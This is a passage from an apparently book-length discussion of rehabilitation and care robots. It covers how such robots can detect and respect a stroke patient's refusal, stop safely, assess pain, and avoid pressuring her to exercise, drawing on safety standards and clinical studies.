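Another reason pushing back is a poor signal of refusal in stroke patients is that many of them have spasticity, in which a muscle tightens by reflex when stretched. If the robot straightens Rosa's elbow, her biceps may pull against it even when she is happy to continue, and the force sensor records much the same thing as it would if she were refusing.

The speed of the movement can help distinguish a reflex from a refusal, because a spastic muscle resists a fast stretch more than a slow one. Suppose Rosa's arm pushes back with 20 newtons when the robot moves at 10 cm per second, but with only 8 newtons at 3 cm per second. This points to a reflex, since a person who wants to stop has no reason to push less hard because the robot has slowed down. The angle of the elbow can also help, because a reflex tends to appear at about the same angle on every repetition. But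 a refusal from someone who dislikes having her arm straightened would tend to do the same, and a spasm can itself make her want to stop.

These tests also require the robot to keep moving the arm of a patient who may have just refused. During arm training, the robot should immediately stop pulling and let the arm move freely, whether the patient is refusing or having a spasm. Then the robot or therapist can ask which it was. If Rosa says it was only a spasm, the exercise can resume more slowly.

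Lifting is the main exception. A robot that loosened its grip at every spasm would drop people, so it has to keep its hold and use another signal, such as speech, to tell whether the person wants to be lowered.

### How often a detector gets it wrong

A detector of patient refusals will unavoidably make some mistakes, and their number depends on how often patients refuse as well as on how good the detector is. In an invented example, a robot makes 1,000 contacts with patients, who refuse 2% of them. Its detector catches 95% of refusals (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of the contacts patients accept (its specificity).

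| | Patient refuses | Patient accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stops | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Robot carries on | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 stops, or 28%, respond to real refusals. One contact in 1,000 continues against the patient's will. False alarms outnumber correct stops because patients accept 49 times as many contacts as they refuse, so a small error rate among accepted contacts produces many stops. If patients refused 10% of contacts, 68% of the same detector's stops would be correct.

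In a bed bath of 40 contacts, like the one described earlier, the robot would stop two or three times, and about two of those stops would be unnecessary. If the patient had a bath every day, the robot would continue despite a refusal about 15 times a year.

These needless stops could harm patients indirectly. A nurse who finds that nearly three out of four stops were unnecessary will get into the habit of pressing "continue", and will sometimes press it when a patient did want the robot to stop.

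A detector that catches 95% of refusals on average can also fail the same few patients every time. Suppose it relies on speech, and catches every refusal from 95 patients in 100 but none from the other five, whose speech it can't recognise. If everyone refuses equally often, its sensitivity is 95%, but those five patients can't use it to stop the robot. Manufacturers should report results separately for people with slurred speech, weak limbs and spasticity. Clinics should also test the detector with each patient before relying on it.

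### The cost of each mistake

How ready should a robot be to stop? Let q be the probability that the patient is refusing, given what the sensors have picked up. Let M be the harm of carrying on over a refusal, and N the harm of stopping needlessly. The expected harm of carrying on is qM, and the expected harm of stopping is (1 − q)N. Stopping is better when qM is the larger of the two, which means when

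M/N > (1 − q)/q

In the example, q is 19/68 when the detector signals a refusal, so the right-hand side is 49/19, or about 2.6. The robot should stop whenever ignoring a refusal is more than 2.6 times as bad as a needless interruption. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the ratio is surely higher for unwanted contact with someone's body. So the robot should stop even though the alarm is probably false.

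When the detector is silent, q is 1/932, so the robot should stop only if the patient would consider an unwanted wipe more than 931 times worse than a needless question. Few people would feel that way about a wipe of the forearm, but some would about the groin, and for them the robot should ask first, however good its detector is.

The same reasoning helps to decide whether to add a second detector. Suppose one detects speech and the other pushing, each with the accuracy above, and the robot stops if either responds. If a refusing patient always does both, and the detectors make their mistakes independently, missed refusals fall from one in 1,000 contacts to one in 20,000, while needless stops rise from 49 in 1,000 to about 96. The second detector is then worth adding if a missed refusal is more than 49 times as bad as a needless stop. It matters more in practice, because many patients will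 only speak or only push, and for some of them it is the only detector that works.

The rule weighs a possible refusal against the harm of interrupting only when it is uncertain whether the patient has refused. Once she clearly has, q is close to 1 and the robot should stop even if stopping is very disruptive. Interruptions are more than an inconvenience, because if Rosa has agreed to a wash and the robot keeps stopping and leaving her wet and cold, it isn't doing what she wants.

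The easiest improvement is to make needless stops less disruptive. If the robot ends the session at every alarm, staff will want a less sensitive detector. If it just withdraws its hand and asks "Shall I go on?", the interruption lasts perhaps ten seconds. Two or three of these would add about 20 to 30 seconds to a 14-minute bath.

### Stopping without dropping the patient

Stopping a robot can itself cause injury. If a lifting robot's motors lose power while it is moving a patient from bed to chair, she may fall. If the motors lock, she is left hanging in the arms of a machine she wants to get away from. The industrial robot maker Universal Robots lists three standard kinds of stop, none of which puts a person down: cutting the power at once, coming to a controlled halt and then cutting the power, and halting with the power on so that the robot holds its position.

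It helps to distinguish four responses to a refusal.

| Response | What happens | When it fits | What must come before any restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The robot stops pushing or pulling and asks whether to go on | The signal is unclear | A yes from the patient |
| Stop | The robot ends the movement and stays still | The patient clearly refuses and is already in a safe position | A fresh explanation and fresh consent |
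| Safe retreat | The robot moves to the nearest safe position, then stops | The patient refuses in the middle of a lift, or with a fork in her mouth | A fresh explanation and fresh consent |
| End of treatment | A member of staff cancels the remaining sessions | The patient wants no more of the therapy | A new decision by the patient |

During a retreat, the robot keeps touching someone who has told it to stop. This is justified only because letting go would be worse, so the robot should take the shortest safe route and do nothing else on the way. If Rosa changes her mind just after leaving the bed, it should put her back on the bed, even if completing the transfer would be simpler for the program. The therapist can also explain beforehand that once Rosa is in the air, "stop" means "put me down at the nearest safe place", so that her consent to the lift covers the retreat.

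If an arm trainer freezes with Rosa's elbow fully stretched, it holds her in the position she was objecting to, so it may need to move back as well as stop. It should relax its pull and support the weight of her arm as it comes down. If she is strapped in, she also needs a way out of the straps so that she can leave.

A robot should never infer that a patient wants to end the treatment. If Rosa says "enough" on Thursday, she might mean this exercise, today's session or all 12 weeks of treatment. The robot has to stop whichever she means, and a therapist can ask her later. It should also never assume that she will be back on Friday because a session is scheduled.

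### What the safety standards require

Two international standards cover these machines. *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers medical robots that treat or support a patient's movement, such as Rosa's arm trainer. *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers robots for non-medical personal care. BSI's *Medical electrical equipment*, the British publication of a draft second edition of the IEC standard, leaves feeding robots, robotic hoists and robotic beds to ISO. ISO confirmed its standard in 2020. By June 2026, its replacement, *Robotics*, which covers service robots generally, was in the final approval phase.

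The IEC distinguishes two safety stops. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, as a last resort to prevent harm, and the robot can't restart automatically afterwards. The robot triggers a protective stop when it detects a possible hazard, and its program may help it restart. During a protective stop the motors may stay on to hold the patient's limb steady, and even an emergency stop doesn't have to cut all power. Both rules make sense for a patient whose weight the robot partly supports.

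Neither of these definitions fits a patient who is in no danger but wants to stop. IEC also refers to a "normal stop", which suits an ordinary refusal. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the 2025 standards for industrial robots added a normal stop, partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop, and require the robot not to drop its load by accident. A patient who is only tired of reaching for targets may hesitate to hit a large red button, so she should have a less dramatic control that works just as well.

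The ISO standard also defines its terms from the point of view of the people who make and run the robot. An operator is the person designated to start, monitor and stop it. A user may be the operator or just the person who benefits. The standard recognises controls for either, but the patient need not be the person designated to stop the robot. "Allowed contact" means any touching that the manufacturer permits, so it could include a wash that Rosa has refused three times.

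Other parts of the standard help Rosa more. ISO requires manufacturers to consider hazards from a robot's wrong decisions and from differences in users' knowledge, experience and physical condition. A manufacturer should therefore find out whether someone with one usable hand can reach the stop control. ISO also ranks safety measures, and designing out the hazard comes first because safeguards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Applied to refusal, this ranking puts a motor that can't overpower Rosa ahead of a detector meant to notice when she objects, and both ahead of an instruction in the manual for carers to watch her face.

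IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2024), an amendment to the rehabilitation standard, requires manufacturers to allow for operators losing "situation awareness", which it defines as the operator's understanding of how the robot is behaving. Under this definition, a therapist supervising four robots might have full situation awareness and still miss a patient shaking her head.

### At home without a therapist

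In a clinic, the therapist makes up for many of these weaknesses by hearing the patient, undoing the straps and asking again next time. At home, Rosa may be alone with the machine, and she becomes its operator as well as the patient. IEC sets additional requirements for medical equipment used at home, but they can't ensure that someone is there to notice a refusal.

In *Clinicians’ Perspectives on Safety, Ethical, and Legal Considerations*, Velmurugan, Holthaus and colleagues asked 11 British health professionals to write down their concerns about rehabilitation robots at home. Only six were physiotherapists or occupational therapists, and the example was a spring-driven hand brace, so these are opinions about machines most of them may never have used at home. Injury was the most common concern, with ten comments. Eight comments were about putting the device on and taking it off, and three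 were about whether patients would have the capacity to consent.

The comments about taking the device off matter for refusal. If Rosa can't remove a robotic glove with her good hand, pressing stop ends the movement, but she has to wear the glove until her daughter comes home. Velmurugan and colleagues recommend magnetic closures and elastic or Velcro straps, which don't need much finger control. They present these as a convenience, but for someone living alone, a strap that opens with one hand is the most reliable stop control on the device because it works even when the software fails.

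They also recommend that motorised devices sense when the user is resisting, especially near the limits of a joint, and give way. A spring-driven device avoids the danger of an electronic fault, and designers can make one that moves only when the user starts the movement. But a spring can't be switched off, so if it is pulling Rosa's fingers open and she wants it to stop, she has to take the device off. The fastenings therefore matter here too. Springs also don't suit people with very little movement of their own.

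Remote monitoring only partly replaces a therapist in the room. A clinician who looks at the week's data can see that Rosa is overtraining, which some of the professionals worried about, or that she has been ending sessions early, but can't stop a session that is already over. The stop control also has to work without an internet connection. If the robot sends Rosa's voice to a distant server to check whether she said "stop", she can't stop it by voice when her router is broken. Velmurugan and colleagues favour doing critical processing on the device itself, partly because an attacker who got in through the network might take control of a machine attached to someone's body.

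A simple precaution would be to begin every home session by testing whether Rosa can stop the robot. The robot would ask her to press the stop button, say "stop" and push against the handle as hard as is comfortable, and it would start the exercise only if at least two of the three worked. The test would remind her that she can stop and how to do it, and the push would show how strong her arm is that day. If she pushes with 30 newtons, the robot could limit its own force to 20. If she can barely push, it should rely on the button and her voice, and if those fail too, she shouldn't train alone.

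A robot should also respond differently to silence at home. In the clinic, if the robot asks "Shall I go on?" and Rosa doesn't answer, the therapist can look up and see whether she is thinking, asleep or unwell. At home, the robot should wait a few seconds, lower her arm, stop pulling and call someone. That isn't enough for a robot that lifts patients, because it can put down a person who doesn't respond but can't tell whether she needs help. Until robots are much better at judging this, a patient who can't get out of the machine by herself should have another person within earshot.

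## Pain, and how a robot should respond to it

A patient may wince and still want the robot to continue, or want it to stop although nothing hurts. A robot that treats every wince as a refusal will cut short exercises the patient has chosen to do, while one that takes cooperation as proof of comfort may hurt the patient for weeks.

A robot can detect a patient's refusal directly when she presses a stop button, but it can only infer her pain from what she says, how her face moves or how her body reacts, because pain is a feeling. *Pain assessment using physiological responses/markers in different types of pain* (Camacho-Navas, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard definition, which describes pain as an unpleasant "sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or possible tissue damage, or feels as if it did.

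### Pain without refusal, and refusal without pain

A robot needs to treat pain and refusal separately because of cases like these:

- Pain that the patient accepts: Rosa's shoulder aches when the robot lifts her arm, but she wants to reach the kitchen shelf again and chooses to go on.
- Refusal without pain: Rosa is tired, bored or frightened, and wants to stop.
- Pain that the patient can't express: a man with severe aphasia has a sore elbow and can't tell anyone.
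- Injury without pain: a stroke or spinal injury has taken away the feeling in a limb, and a strap rubs the skin raw without the patient noticing.

A robot that stops only for pain will interrupt Rosa when she wants to continue and carry on when she is frightened. If it stops only for refusals, it will treat Rosa correctly in both situations, but it will go on hurting the man with aphasia unless he finds a way to object. Neither signal protects the patient with the numb limb.

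Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) note in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek* that badly managed pain can lead people with dementia to reject care. If a patient who can't describe her pain pushes the robot away, the robot should stop because she is refusing, and a person should then find out whether she is in pain.

Patients with numb limbs need protection that doesn't depend on their feeling pain. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a randomised trial, reports two fractures linked to the exoskeleton. Both happened without a fall, while patients were starting to stand and step in the device. X-rays suggested that the patients may already have had an undiagnosed broken heel bone, which someone with normal feeling would probably have noticed. Examining them beforehand might have helped in a way that a better pain detector could not. After these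 fractures, the researchers X-rayed the feet of everyone they screened, and no more device-related fractures occurred.

### The harms that trials have recorded

Harm is best documented for robots that train walking. In *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2020) reviewed 50 studies of stationary gait trainers, with 985 participants. They counted more than 169 adverse events that were either linked to the training or unexplained. These affected 79 to 124 participants (8 to 13%).

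More than half of the events were injuries or discomfort in the skin and the tissue under it, such as redness, bruises and groin pain from the harness. Another 40 affected muscles, joints or bones, and 21 involved dizziness or changes in blood pressure. Only three were severe: a broken shin bone, an open skin wound and a damaged tendon. Some events involved no pain. One patient dropped out of Lokomat training for fear of the machine, and another felt trapped by the straps of a HAL suit.

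The totals are imprecise because many of the reports were vague. One study mentioned "some minor bruising" without saying how many patients had it. Only about half of the reports gave a suspected cause, and most didn't say how long the patient had trained before the harm appeared. The review also left out studies that didn't mention adverse events, so its totals can't show how often harm occurs among all patients. Abstracts seldom mention harm, and reading the full papers provides only some of the missing information.

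Footplate machines and exoskeletons seem to cause different injuries. Footplate machines had more skin and soft-tissue events (13.5 per 100 people, compared with 7.7 for exoskeletons), while exoskeletons had more muscle, joint and bone events (5.6 per 100, compared with 1.4). A plausible cause of the joint problems is that an exoskeleton's hinge never lines up exactly with a human knee, so the machine strains the joint. The misalignment also makes the cuffs slide and press on the skin as the leg bends. Footplate machines hold the leg at fewer points.

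However, both differences depend on very few studies. Two studies of LokoHelp, a footplate machine, had 22 participants in total and accounted for 44 of the roughly 48 soft-tissue events, mostly discomfort from the harness. One study of children on the Lokomat accounted for 31 of the 35 muscle, joint and bone events in exoskeletons. These figures are not a sound basis for a clinic's choice of machine.

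*The effectiveness of robotic-assisted gait training for paediatric gait disorders* (Lefmann, Russo and Hillier, 2017) describes a study in which researchers asked children about problems and then examined them to confirm their answers. Of 89 children, 38 (43%) had at least one problem. The 47 events included 16 cases of muscle pain, 14 of joint pain, 12 of reddened skin and four of open skin lesions. The rate is at least three times the average in Bessler's review. Children may be more easily hurt than adults, but the simplest explanation is that researchers in most other studies didn't ask participants about problems.

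A patient with partial paralysis of the legs had completed 18 half-hour sessions on a Lokomat. At the start of the nineteenth, the patient complained of pain at the front of the knee, and doctors found a broken shin bone. A test then showed low bone density. The case report describes no unusual event that could explain the injury. A patient with no feeling in that leg might not have complained, and might have gone on training with the fracture.

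For arm robots, NICE pooled five trials that counted injuries and pain. These affected 69 of 285 people who trained with a robot (24%) and 71 of 270 who had other treatment (26%). The pooled estimate is nevertheless three more people affected per 100 with robots, because the method gave the trials fairly similar weights, although one trial, in which the robot group did better, supplied 104 of the 140 cases. The confidence interval runs from seven fewer people affected per 100 to 13 more, so the robots could be somewhat safer or somewhat riskier than the alternatives.

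Reported rates of pain also vary widely between trials. One trial found none among 34 people, and the largest found it in nearly half of 215. The difference probably has more to do with how thoroughly the researchers checked for pain than with the treatments. Rosa's therapist can tell her that soreness is common in arm training with or without a robot.

### Asking patients and observing them

Doctors usually measure pain by asking the patient to rate it. On a numerical rating scale, the patient picks a number from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). On a visual analogue scale, the patient marks a point on a 100 mm line, and on a verbal scale, the patient chooses a word. Anxiety and expectations affect the answers, and people use the numbers differently, so one patient's 4 may not equal another's. But if the same patient says 2 at the start of a session and 5 after ten minutes,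 something has changed.

A robot can ask for a numerical pain rating more often than a busy therapist can, and it could also let the patient report pain without being asked. In *An Experimental and Clinical Physiological Signal Dataset for Automated Pain Recognition* (Gouverneur, Badura and colleagues, 2024), volunteers rated their pain continuously on a computerised scale while a device heated their forearm. Rosa could do something similar with her good hand while the robot moves her other one.

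For people who can't report their pain, staff use checklists of visible and audible signs. One, PAINAD, covers breathing, moans and cries, facial expression, body language, and how easily the person can be consoled. Each item scores 0 to 2, and a total of 2 or more out of 10 counts as pain. PainChek, a commercial app, scans the patient's face for three seconds and looks for nine signs of pain. The user then ticks off up to 33 others, such as noises or guarded movement. A score of 0 to 6 means no pain, and 16 or more means severe pain.

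Sampson and colleagues compared PAINAD and PainChek in 63 people with dementia on London hospital wards, most of whom couldn't consent for themselves. The scores correlated moderately when patients were at rest (0.53) and strongly after they had moved, for example from bed to chair (0.79). This is encouraging for physiotherapy, where pain usually comes with movement. But the tools differed in how often they indicated pain. At rest, PAINAD classed 40% of patients as in pain, whereas only 14% of PainChek ratings were above its "no pain" band. After movement, the figures were 51% and 33%. Anyone who builds such a scale into a robot's rules has to choose a cut-off, and the choice could double or halve the number of patients the robot responds to.

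*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) compared the app with another checklist, the Abbey Pain Scale, in 103 American nursing-home residents with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. The two agreed in 93% of cases without pain and 69% of cases with mild pain. The app's predictive value for severe pain was only 38%, which the researchers attributed to the small number of residents with severe pain. Two of the five researchers work for PainChek. Neither study compared the app with patients' own reports of pain, because most patients couldn't give them.

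These tools take a person a minute or two to use, so they suit checks before and after a session but don't give a robot a continuous signal. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia*, a review of 34 articles, found that human observers judged most of the signs and that only a handful of studies used software.

### Can a robot recognise pain by itself?

Most attempts to read pain from the face start from a score that psychologists developed for human observers. It adds up four things that faces tend to do in pain:

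score = brow lowering + (raised cheeks or tightened eyelids, whichever is greater) + (wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, whichever is greater) + closed eyes

The first three parts each run from 0 to 5, and closed eyes add 1, so the maximum is 16. If Rosa lowers her brow strongly (3), tightens her eyelids (4), raises her cheeks a little (2), wrinkles her nose slightly (1) and shuts her eyes (1), she scores 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9. But she might pull the same face while concentrating on a difficult reach.

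Software can match human observers fairly well at recognising pain in faces, even during movement. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* describes a test on older people filmed during potentially painful physiotherapy manoeuvres. Given one frame showing pain and one without, the software would rank the painful one higher about 86% of the time for people with dementia and 85% for people without. However, the test used a facial score, not the patients' own reports, to decide which frames showed pain.

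Facial pain scores can be a poor guide to the pain patients report. For *ReMiX-MAE*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) filmed 36 people with chronic pain at an American pain clinic before and after injections, and asked them to rate their pain. There was almost no correlation (−0.07) between patients' ratings and their average facial scores. Some patients scored high because they were talking, and others reported severe pain with an almost neutral face.

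The researchers then trained software to sort the videos into five levels of pain. Its best average accuracy was about 25%, roughly what it would have scored by always guessing the most common level, even though the researchers had removed eight recordings in which the face and the rating disagreed most. Chronic pain may show less in the face than a sudden twinge in the shoulder, so a robot might do better with Rosa's wince. It still shouldn't take a calm face as a sign of comfort.

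Sensors on the skin do better, but mostly in laboratories. Hihn, Eisawy and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment*, used sweating and heart signals from 87 people whom earlier researchers had exposed to painful heat for four seconds at a time. The software distinguished no pain from the strongest pain with 86% accuracy in people whose data it hadn't been trained on. Its accuracy fell to 35% across five levels, compared with 20% for guessing. A few labelled examples from the person being tested raised this to 40%.

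An accuracy of 86% would be far too low for continuous monitoring. Each judgement covers 4.5 seconds, so a 45-minute arm session contains 600 of them. If the software were wrong about 14% of painless moments, it would raise 84 false alarms in a session in which Rosa felt no pain, or about one every half minute. If the robot paused for ten seconds each time, the pauses would take up 14 minutes.

Exercise would probably make matters worse, because Rosa's heart rate and sweating will rise simply from working hard, whereas the volunteers sat through brief bursts of heat with rests in between. *Multimodal Signal Analysis for Pain Recognition in Physiotherapy Using Wavelet Scattering Transform* also notes that people with chronic pain who exercise by themselves change how they move to protect the sore part, but patients don't do this when a therapist's hands cause the pain, because they can't control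 it. A robot that moves Rosa's arm for her is more like the therapist's hands, so she may not guard her shoulder when it hurts, even if the designer expects her to.

Gouverneur and colleagues have started to close this gap by recording 49 patients during real physiotherapy, as well as 55 healthy people exposed to heat. They put muscle sensors on the patients' foreheads to detect frowning and had them hold a device that measured involuntary clenching. Clenching would be a poor signal in Rosa's weak hand, which may tighten because of spasticity, so the sensor would be better in her good hand.

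Much of the available software is still built on data about pain induced in laboratories. *OpenAHBU* (2026), a free toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, includes a pain estimator that its developers built from two datasets, one using heat and the other electric shocks. A robotics company could quickly add the estimator to an arm trainer, but it could not learn from those datasets how well the estimator works on pain from a stiff shoulder.

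Pain detectors can also be less accurate on older faces. In *SynPAIN*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) used AI to generate 5,355 pairs of faces, each with a neutral expression and another one, such as pain or laughter. They tested a leading pain detector for older adults on these images. Given one face in pain and one not, it gave the face in pain the higher score 73% of the time for young faces and 66% for old ones, where guessing would give 50%. A commercial program failed to find a face in 12% of the pain images, compared with 1% of the neutral ones. For images of Black people in pain, the failure rate was 30%.

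These were artificial faces, so the exact figures may not carry over to patients, but the tests showed a dangerous kind of error. If the program can't find Rosa's face, the robot must treat her pain as unknown, not as zero. Taati and colleagues also note that existing datasets don't capture the facial weakness that often follows a stroke. The detector they tested partly allows for such weakness by comparing each face with a neutral picture of the same person.

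Even a reliable pain detector might not locate the pain. *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling* (2026) reports that body signals were much better for detecting a volunteer's pain (a score of 0.82 out of 1) than for locating it (0.55). Rosa might be wincing because of her hip, which the arm robot isn't touching.

Camacho-Navas and colleagues reviewed 89 studies of body signals and concluded that no objective method of measuring pain is widely accepted in standard practice. For now, a detector's reading can be a reason for a robot to ask Rosa how she feels, but not a reason to skip the question.

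### Limits on force and pressure

Designers can also avoid causing pain by limiting how hard a robot presses. ISO's 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people bases its limits for each body region on tests of how much pressure it took to hurt healthy adults. The bed-bathing system PrioriTouch starts with limits of no more than 70% of a typical pain threshold.

Force limits based on a group's median discomfort threshold protect the average person better than the sensitive one. In Bessler's cuff experiment with healthy volunteers, a limit at 70% of the median would have been 70 newtons, but the most sensitive volunteer felt discomfort at 40 newtons.

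A limit in newtons also doesn't account for the area of contact. Suppose a strap presses on Rosa's forearm with 20 newtons, the cap suggested earlier for a home robot. Over 40 square centimetres, the pressure is a gentle 0.5 newtons per square centimetre. If the strap twists so that only 2 square centimetres of its edge touch the skin, the pressure rises to 10 newtons per square centimetre, 20 times as much, but the force sensor gives the same reading.

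Tests of pain thresholds usually last seconds, whereas a cuff may press on the same patch of skin for 45 minutes. Skin can break down under a steady pressure that doesn't hurt much at first. Bessler and colleagues wrote in 2020 that safe ranges of force for patients training with a robot were "yet to be defined". Sideways rubbing, called shear, is especially hard to measure, and a badly aligned cuff causes a lot of it.

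The more fundamental weakness is that frail skin doesn't tear at the same point at which healthy adults feel pain. Skin thins with age, and many people take drugs after a stroke that make them bruise easily. Bessler and colleagues warn that small skin injuries can lead to complications in people with poor circulation or reduced feeling. None of the studies with healthy participants in their review reported any harm, but these involved only 14 people for one day each, so they offer little reassurance about a 12-week programme for a 74-year-old.

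A therapist can reduce the risk by setting the limit well below the healthy threshold and checking the skin under the straps after every session. Patients who can't feel the strap also need checks during the session. In one case in the review, a patient had a first skin injury after only two hours of robot walking, spread over five sessions. Wrapping the legs in soft polymer sheets and elastic bandages helped.

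### What the robot should do when Rosa winces

Suppose the robot is raising Rosa's arm towards a target, and she winces when it reaches 70 degrees. It has four reasonable responses.

| Response | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Rosa can say whether it hurts, where, and whether she wants to go on | Some patients can't answer, and others say "I'm fine" out of habit |
| Reduce the force or range | It can ease the strain without ending the exercise | The robot may change the wrong thing, or take away training she wanted |
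| Pause | It prevents further movement while someone works out what is wrong | The next repetition will hurt just as much if nothing changes |
| Call a person | A therapist can examine the shoulder and look under the strap | It takes time, and staff may stop hurrying if the robot calls about every wince |

A robot can reduce its force without bothering anyone, but whether this helps depends on the cause of the pain. If Rosa's arm is following the planned path, the robot is hardly pulling on it, so reducing the force makes little difference and her shoulder still reaches 70 degrees. She needs a smaller range of movement. If the pain comes from a tight muscle, the robot should move more slowly, and if it comes from the strap, someone has to refit it. Asking her is the quickest way to find the cause.

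The robot should therefore pause, take the strain off her shoulder by lowering the arm slightly, and ask where it hurts, how much, and whether she wants to continue. Rosa and her therapist could agree beforehand on a pain rating above which the robot changes the exercise, such as 4 out of 10:

- If she says 3 and wants to go on, the robot continues as before and records the answer.
- If she says 5 but wants to go on, it limits the movement to 60 degrees and asks again after the next repetition.
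- If she still says 5, it ends that exercise and calls the therapist.
- If the pain is sudden and sharp, or she doesn't answer, it calls the therapist immediately.
- If she wants to stop, it stops, whatever the number.

The numbers are only an example, and nobody has tested these rules in a trial. The rules have the robot use Rosa's pain rating to adjust the exercise, but leave it to Rosa to decide whether to continue.

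A robot should always pause when the patient says "ouch", since a pause is only a minor interruption. It shouldn't pause for every alarm from a detector that gives two false alarms a minute. It could save those alarms for the next natural break and ask the patient a single question then, unless several arrive close together or the patient's arm begins to resist.

This sequence doesn't work for patients who can't answer. For them, the robot should reduce the strain and call a person earlier, and that person can assess pain with a checklist such as PAINAD. Patients with a numb limb may never wince, so the robot should call someone at fixed intervals.

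Calling a person also restores the therapist's touch, which patients often lose in robot therapy, according to *Robot-mediated physical Human-Human Interaction in Neurorehabilitation* (2025). *Therapist-Robot-Patient Physical Interaction is Worth a Thousand Words* (2026) describes a system that lets a therapist remotely guide a patient's joints through the robot. Its developers suggest that therapists could use it to promptly correct a patient's posture, and that physical cues may suit people with cognitive impairments better than complex instructions. A remote therapist could perhaps help Rosa find a less painful way to lift her arm, but couldn't look under the strap.

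### Is some pain part of recovery?

Many therapists would tell Rosa that some pain is part of recovery, and they are partly right, since muscles ache after unaccustomed work. In *Safety, Feasibility and Efficacy of Lokomat® and Armeo®Spring Training*, a study of young cancer survivors who trained on walking and arm devices, the most common complaints were joint pain and delayed muscle soreness. Patients could often keep the same intensity and schedule, and nobody withdrew because of these problems. They also became fitter and stronger. If the devices had stopped at every ache, the patients might have missed those gains and learned to fear movement.

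However, the study was small, and its participants were young and recovering from cancer treatment, not a stroke. Rosa's weak muscles may no longer hold her shoulder joint in place, so pulling on her arm can injure the joint. Muscle ache the next day is much less worrying than pain inside the joint during the movement. Pain that gets worse from one session to the next, or continues when she rests, also needs an examination before she trains again.

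*Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* describes a 52-year-old man with paralysed legs who reported more pain and fatigue a month after he began training. His doctors didn't change his medication, and he kept training. A month later he had dizziness and low blood pressure after three sessions in a row, and the training ended. The earlier complaint may have been unrelated, as he already had nerve pain and a history of low blood pressure. He was also the only one of 33 patients with a device-related problem. But an increase in pain and fatigue is still a good reason to check a patient's blood pressure, which takes a minute.

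*Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a review of 38 studies, found that pain, fatigue and pressure marks mostly appeared when patients first wore a device or after the training became more intense. Adjusting the device or the programme usually solved these problems. When Rosa's therapist raises the difficulty, the robot could ask about pain more often for the next few sessions.

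How much pain is worth bearing also depends on what the patient gains. Arm robots seem to give patients a little more movement but probably don't make daily life easier, so the argument for pushing through pain is weaker than it would be for a treatment that restored the use of a hand. Rosa may still think a small chance of improvement is worth a sore shoulder.

Therapists know more than Rosa about which pains are harmless, but they can't know how much a pain bothers her. *Usability and Safety of the ATLAS 2030 Robotic Gait Device*, a study of children in a walking exoskeleton, describes the few episodes of pain in its own and earlier trials as "mild and acceptable". A clinician can roughly judge whether pain is mild, but the patient should decide whether it is acceptable, together with the parents if the patient is a young child. If a pain Rosa rates as 3 is too much for her today, the robot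 should stop, even if her therapist is right that the ache is harmless.

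## Encouragement, pressure and deception in robot exercise

On some days Rosa has no pain but doesn't feel like training. Her therapist can accept that or try to change her mind. Persuasion is a normal part of the job, because hospital patients who get moving early tend to do better, but it can also wear a patient down until she agrees just to be left alone. Robots now do some of this persuading, through what they say and how hard they make the exercise.

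### From giving reasons to using force

The psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum ranked the pressures that staff put on mental health patients, from persuasion to compulsion. A similar ranking works in physiotherapy for patients who have decision-making capacity but are reluctant to move.

| Way of moving Rosa | Example | Is her "yes" still free? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | "If you don't move that elbow, it may stiffen." | Yes, if the reasons are true |
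| Encouraging | "You managed eight yesterday. Shall we try two?" | Yes |
| Offering a reward | A game she likes at the end of the session | Usually |
| Pressing | Asking for the fifth time, or "I'll be so disappointed" | Doubtful |
| Threatening | "Skip today and I'll cancel your other therapy." | No |
| Forcing | Starting the motors while she says no | She hasn't said yes |

An offer differs from a threat in what happens if Rosa says no. Turning down the game leaves her no worse off than before, but losing her other therapy would leave her worse off than she has a right to be, since her therapist told her that she would keep it. Warning her that her elbow may stiffen isn't a threat, because the therapist doesn't control whether it does. A reward can also put too much pressure on her. If it is an extra hour with her daughter, and Rosa is lonely, she may feel that she can't refuse.

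Pressure is harder to judge than encouragement or deception. *Persuasion or coercion?* reports discussions among 227 mental health professionals in nine countries about whether various ways of influencing patients amounted to informal coercion. One nurse said persuasion did not, because patients should hear the facts from staff. The study places "interpersonal leverage", using the patient's relationship with the carer, between persuasion and inducement. For Rosa, leverage seems worse than a small reward, because she can ignore a game but has to put up with her therapist's disappointment.

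Repetition can turn even mild persuasion into pressure. Some child psychiatry staff interviewed for *Perceived determinants of the use of coercion* said they kept up their persuasion to wear down a patient's resistance. A robot can do this without getting tired or embarrassed. If Rosa wants to stop and each prompt has a one in ten chance of making her give in, the chance that she has given in after seven prompts is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Her eventual "yes" would be weak evidence of what she wanted. Consent stops being free roughly when a patient loses something she is entitled to by refusing, including being left in peace.

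In *Physiotherapy Students’ Experiences about Ethical Situations Encountered in Clinical Practices*, a student describes a physiotherapist who moved a patient's limbs although the patient had explained several times that he didn't want it. A robot that continues an exercise after the patient refuses is also using force, even if the movement doesn't look violent.

Physiotherapists also work under pressure to free up beds. If Rosa's therapist presses her because the hospital wants her home by Friday, the therapist isn't acting for Rosa's good, so this isn't even paternalism.

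### The argument for temporary paternalism

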